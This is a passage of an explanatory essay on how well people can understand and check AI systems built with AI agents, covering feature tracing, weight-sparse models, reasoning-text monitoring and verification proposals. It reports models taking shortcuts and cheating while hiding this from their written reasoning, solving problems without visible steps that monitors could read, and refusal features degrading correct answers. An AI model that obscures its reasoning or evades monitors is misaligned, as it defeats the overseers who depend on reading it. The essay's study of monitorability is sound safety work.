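The agents' papers were also hard to understand. Kirgis and colleagues found the first drafts inscrutable and asked for a more accessible version, but one of the original authors still called the result "dense and heavily hedged". The agents had provided code to reproduce every result, in a sprawling set of folders, so an outsider could reproduce the numbers but might still struggle to say what the agent had found. The researchers read the code and logs and found no sign that the agents had concealed or misrepresented experiments.

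This study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same way, but companies have released stronger models since.

Anthropic has some evidence that models' judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude chose a poor next step, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested a better step than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen a strong next step, the models suggested a better one only about 20% of the time. Another copy of Claude judged all the suggestions, which is a reason for some caution.

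### Taking a network apart

Having a language model's weights is not enough to understand them. The model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in dozens of steps, called layers. Anyone with the weights can calculate every activation exactly, just as engineers can simulate the fields in a pixelated radio structure, but the calculation doesn't show what any of the numbers are for.

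Looking at one artificial neuron at a time doesn't help much either, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore usually work in these steps:

1. They train a second network to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few *features* from a very long list. Many features turn out to stand for something recognisable, such as a city or a request for harmful advice.
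2. They label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.
3. They trace which features influence one another and the model's output.
4. They strengthen or weaken a feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes as their explanation predicts.

The last step is much like clamping cells in Thompson's circuit. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used it to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a two-choice quiz. The model answered all 129 questions correctly, but when the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They found that features for detecting harm were interacting with a feature for refusal, which kept the model from attending to the correct option. Weakening the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%, with about nine questions still wrong, so their explanation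 accounts for most of the effect.

Such successes are far from a full account of a model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The features leave out part of the activations, so a traced explanation can miss something important. Each explanation also covers only one prompt or one narrow behaviour. Even a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human work, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

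Faster methods give less detail. For example, the Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in the middle of a network would affect its output, and uses the estimate to list the concepts the network is representing at that point. The lens averages over many positions in a text, and some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the list. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that learns to ignore the noisiest ones. Even a perfect list would show only which concepts are present, not how the network computes with them.

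Two leading interpretability teams have lowered their aims. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring its progress on them. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but it now mostly wants results that help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. It needs to find out why models have misbehaved, including in attacks on real computer systems, and to catch problems that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning text. Neither team expects to reach full understanding in time for the models that companies are building now, though neither says it is impossible.

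### Weights trained to be readable

To make the weights easier to understand from the start, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models in which nearly all of the weights had to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron in these models has only a few connections to trace, whereas a neuron in an ordinary model may take input from thousands of others. Like a design rule in a digital circuit, the restriction limits how the parts can interact.

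The researchers then picked simple tasks and removed as much of the model as they could without hurting its performance. In one task, the model had to close a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit is easy to describe. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

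To check the explanation, they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value, and the model could still do the task. When they instead removed the circuit's few parts, the model failed. Across their tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

Another circuit tracks nested brackets by averaging a signal over the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that a long enough text would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Legibility is supposed to make it possible to predict failures in new conditions this way.

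A sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability. At a given size, sparser weights make the model less capable. Larger models offer a better trade-off, but the researchers could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and leading language models are thousands of times larger. The researchers also have early results on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones, which would take much less computing than replacing them.

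### What the reasoning text shows

Reasoning text is the easiest part of an AI system to read, so companies often have one model read another's reasoning and actions and flag anything suspicious. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

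A model can also write a clear explanation that is wrong. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, and it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. Its features showed that it had instead used one path to estimate the sum and another to work out the last digit, then combined the two.

Text that a model writes while it works may be more reliable, at least on hard problems, because the model needs to write down its intermediate steps. Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* tested this on 11 models by adding hints to questions. The models often followed a simple hint without admitting it, but rarely did so when using the hint required real calculation.

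But models now need to write down less of their reasoning than they used to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In one test, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any steps. The hardest it solved would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they have difficulty doing this over very long texts. AISI has no figures on how often models do it unprompted. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, write that some of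 the changes came faster than they expected.

Dhoot's result is therefore encouraging only for problems that are hard for the model, and fewer problems are hard for each new model.

Training can also change what the reasoning text reveals. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a big improvement and missed this increase.

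We would expect this from the search loop. A model can avoid a penalty on text about shortcuts by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and the objective rewards both equally. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a model that kept cheating on programming tasks while its reasoning stopped showing its intention to cheat. Google cites its own accident as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

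### Does it matter who builds the system?

Some people would say that having AI build AI systems makes little difference to how interpretable they are, because nobody understood the weights when people built them either. The premise is widely accepted. Anthropic's interpretability team, for example, introduces its research by saying of language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

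Others worry that AI systems that build AI will replace the part of the process that people did understand, and eventually the people who understood it. *When AI starts writing itself*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, warns that automating AI research could make it harder for people to understand or control what follows, and that companies have strong incentives to remove people from the process. Anthropic as a company shares this worry. In one future it considers, today's rare misbehaviour compounds as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood".

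If the training recipe stays the same, using agents to build AI systems changes little, because an agent and a person who run the same code will get equally obscure weights. But agents are used to find better recipes, and the recipe affects how much people can learn about the model. The sparse models show that people can make a model somewhat more legible by using more computing power. An agent looking for the most capable model per dollar would reject that tradeoff, and it would accept an architecture that does more of its reasoning without writing it out. Google's AlphaChip couldn't make a chip's logic harder to follow, because engineers had fixed the netlist before it started, but agents that choose the recipe have no such limit unless people impose one.

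People also use the training recipe to explain a model's behavior. Google could find a likely cause for the rise in unmentioned shortcuts without reverse-engineering any weights, because the misplaced penalty was part of the training process. If agents had set up the run and nobody had looked at the details, people might have seen only that the model mentioned shortcuts less often.

However, a recipe can be readable whoever came up with it, so the worry about losing the recipe is partly overstated. Lion, for example, is three lines long. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* discusses a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, which keeps a record of each improvement. One improvement, a human-designed optimizer called Muon, cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Anyone can study such an entry and test whether it works, and that would still be true if an agent had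 written it. A readable recipe can still work for unclear reasons, as Lion does, but the recipe itself would become obscure if agents came to prefer learning rules like DiscoRL, which is a neural network.

The loss of people who know the recipe is harder to dismiss. Someone still has to read the record, and the two agent-written papers show how tiring that can be. Researchers also learn what tends to go wrong by running their own experiments, and they will learn less if they only approve an agent's summary. Google's 88% figure suggests that people were still closely involved in most code changes in October 2026, so this loss is more a risk for the next few years than a current problem. It still seems the more useful concern of the two, because people can act on it by deciding which parts of the process to keep reading.

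### Proposals for checking AI-built AI

People cannot read everything that agents produce, so one proposal is to have AI write explanations and then test them. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe in a sentence what activates each of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activity from the description alone. This test is close to Kim and colleagues' definition of interpretability, with a language model in place of the human user. Only about 1,000 descriptions, or one in 300, scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

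Even a high score can be misleading. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates, and found little evidence that the neurons played the causal role the explanations implied. A good test would therefore need to include interventions, as in the work on the harm quiz.

AI reviewers of research have a related weakness. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But it listed serious flaws next to minor ones, so the agents gave them similar weight. One outside reviewing tool was more lenient, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. Since both papers were bad, we can't tell from this study whether the stricter reviewers would have recognised a good one.

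Developers could also train models to be legible. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* that training a model only to get school mathematics problems right can make its solutions harder to follow. They then trained it to write correct solutions that a much weaker model could verify, and trained an adversary to write wrong solutions that looked right, which forced the weaker model to check more carefully. People with limited time became better at judging the correct solutions, though the model lost some accuracy.

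Google's misplaced penalty accidentally rewarded reasoning that omitted something, whereas Kirchner and colleagues rewarded solutions that passed a check. But the check covered only the written solution to a problem with a known answer, and did not show that the text described the calculation inside the network.

Outside evaluators can test a system without depending on its builders' account of it. AISI's figures on unwritten reasoning, for example, come from its tests of leading models before their release. How much evaluators can learn depends on what they can see. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* points out that many newer models show outsiders only a summary of their reasoning, so outsiders who study that text are partly judging the summary.

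If agents help build a model, testing it only once it is finished may also be too late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. AISI wants to work out shared technical practices with developers but does not intend to impose requirements. If evaluators could also examine the recipe, they could look for mistakes like Google's misplaced penalty before the model was finished.

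Formal proof works best on the code, as with the Rust compiler's checks on Bun, and is much harder for the weights. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, but each network had only 300 neurons. People could also state precisely what the networks should do in the situations the proofs covered, such as when another aircraft is far away and much slower, whereas nobody has a comparable definition of honest advice.

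In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny networks, built like language models, to pick the largest of a few numbers, then proved minimum levels of accuracy for them. One way to prove a network's accuracy is to run every input, but four numbers from 0 to 63 already allow 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. A shorter proof can use the fact that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies the one it attends to most. The researchers compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs and found that the shorter ones seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism. More accurate understanding also let them guarantee higher accuracy. The main obstacle was the part of the weights with no apparent structure. A short proof has to assume the worst case for that part, and in a large network those worst cases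 could add up until the guarantee is too weak to be useful.
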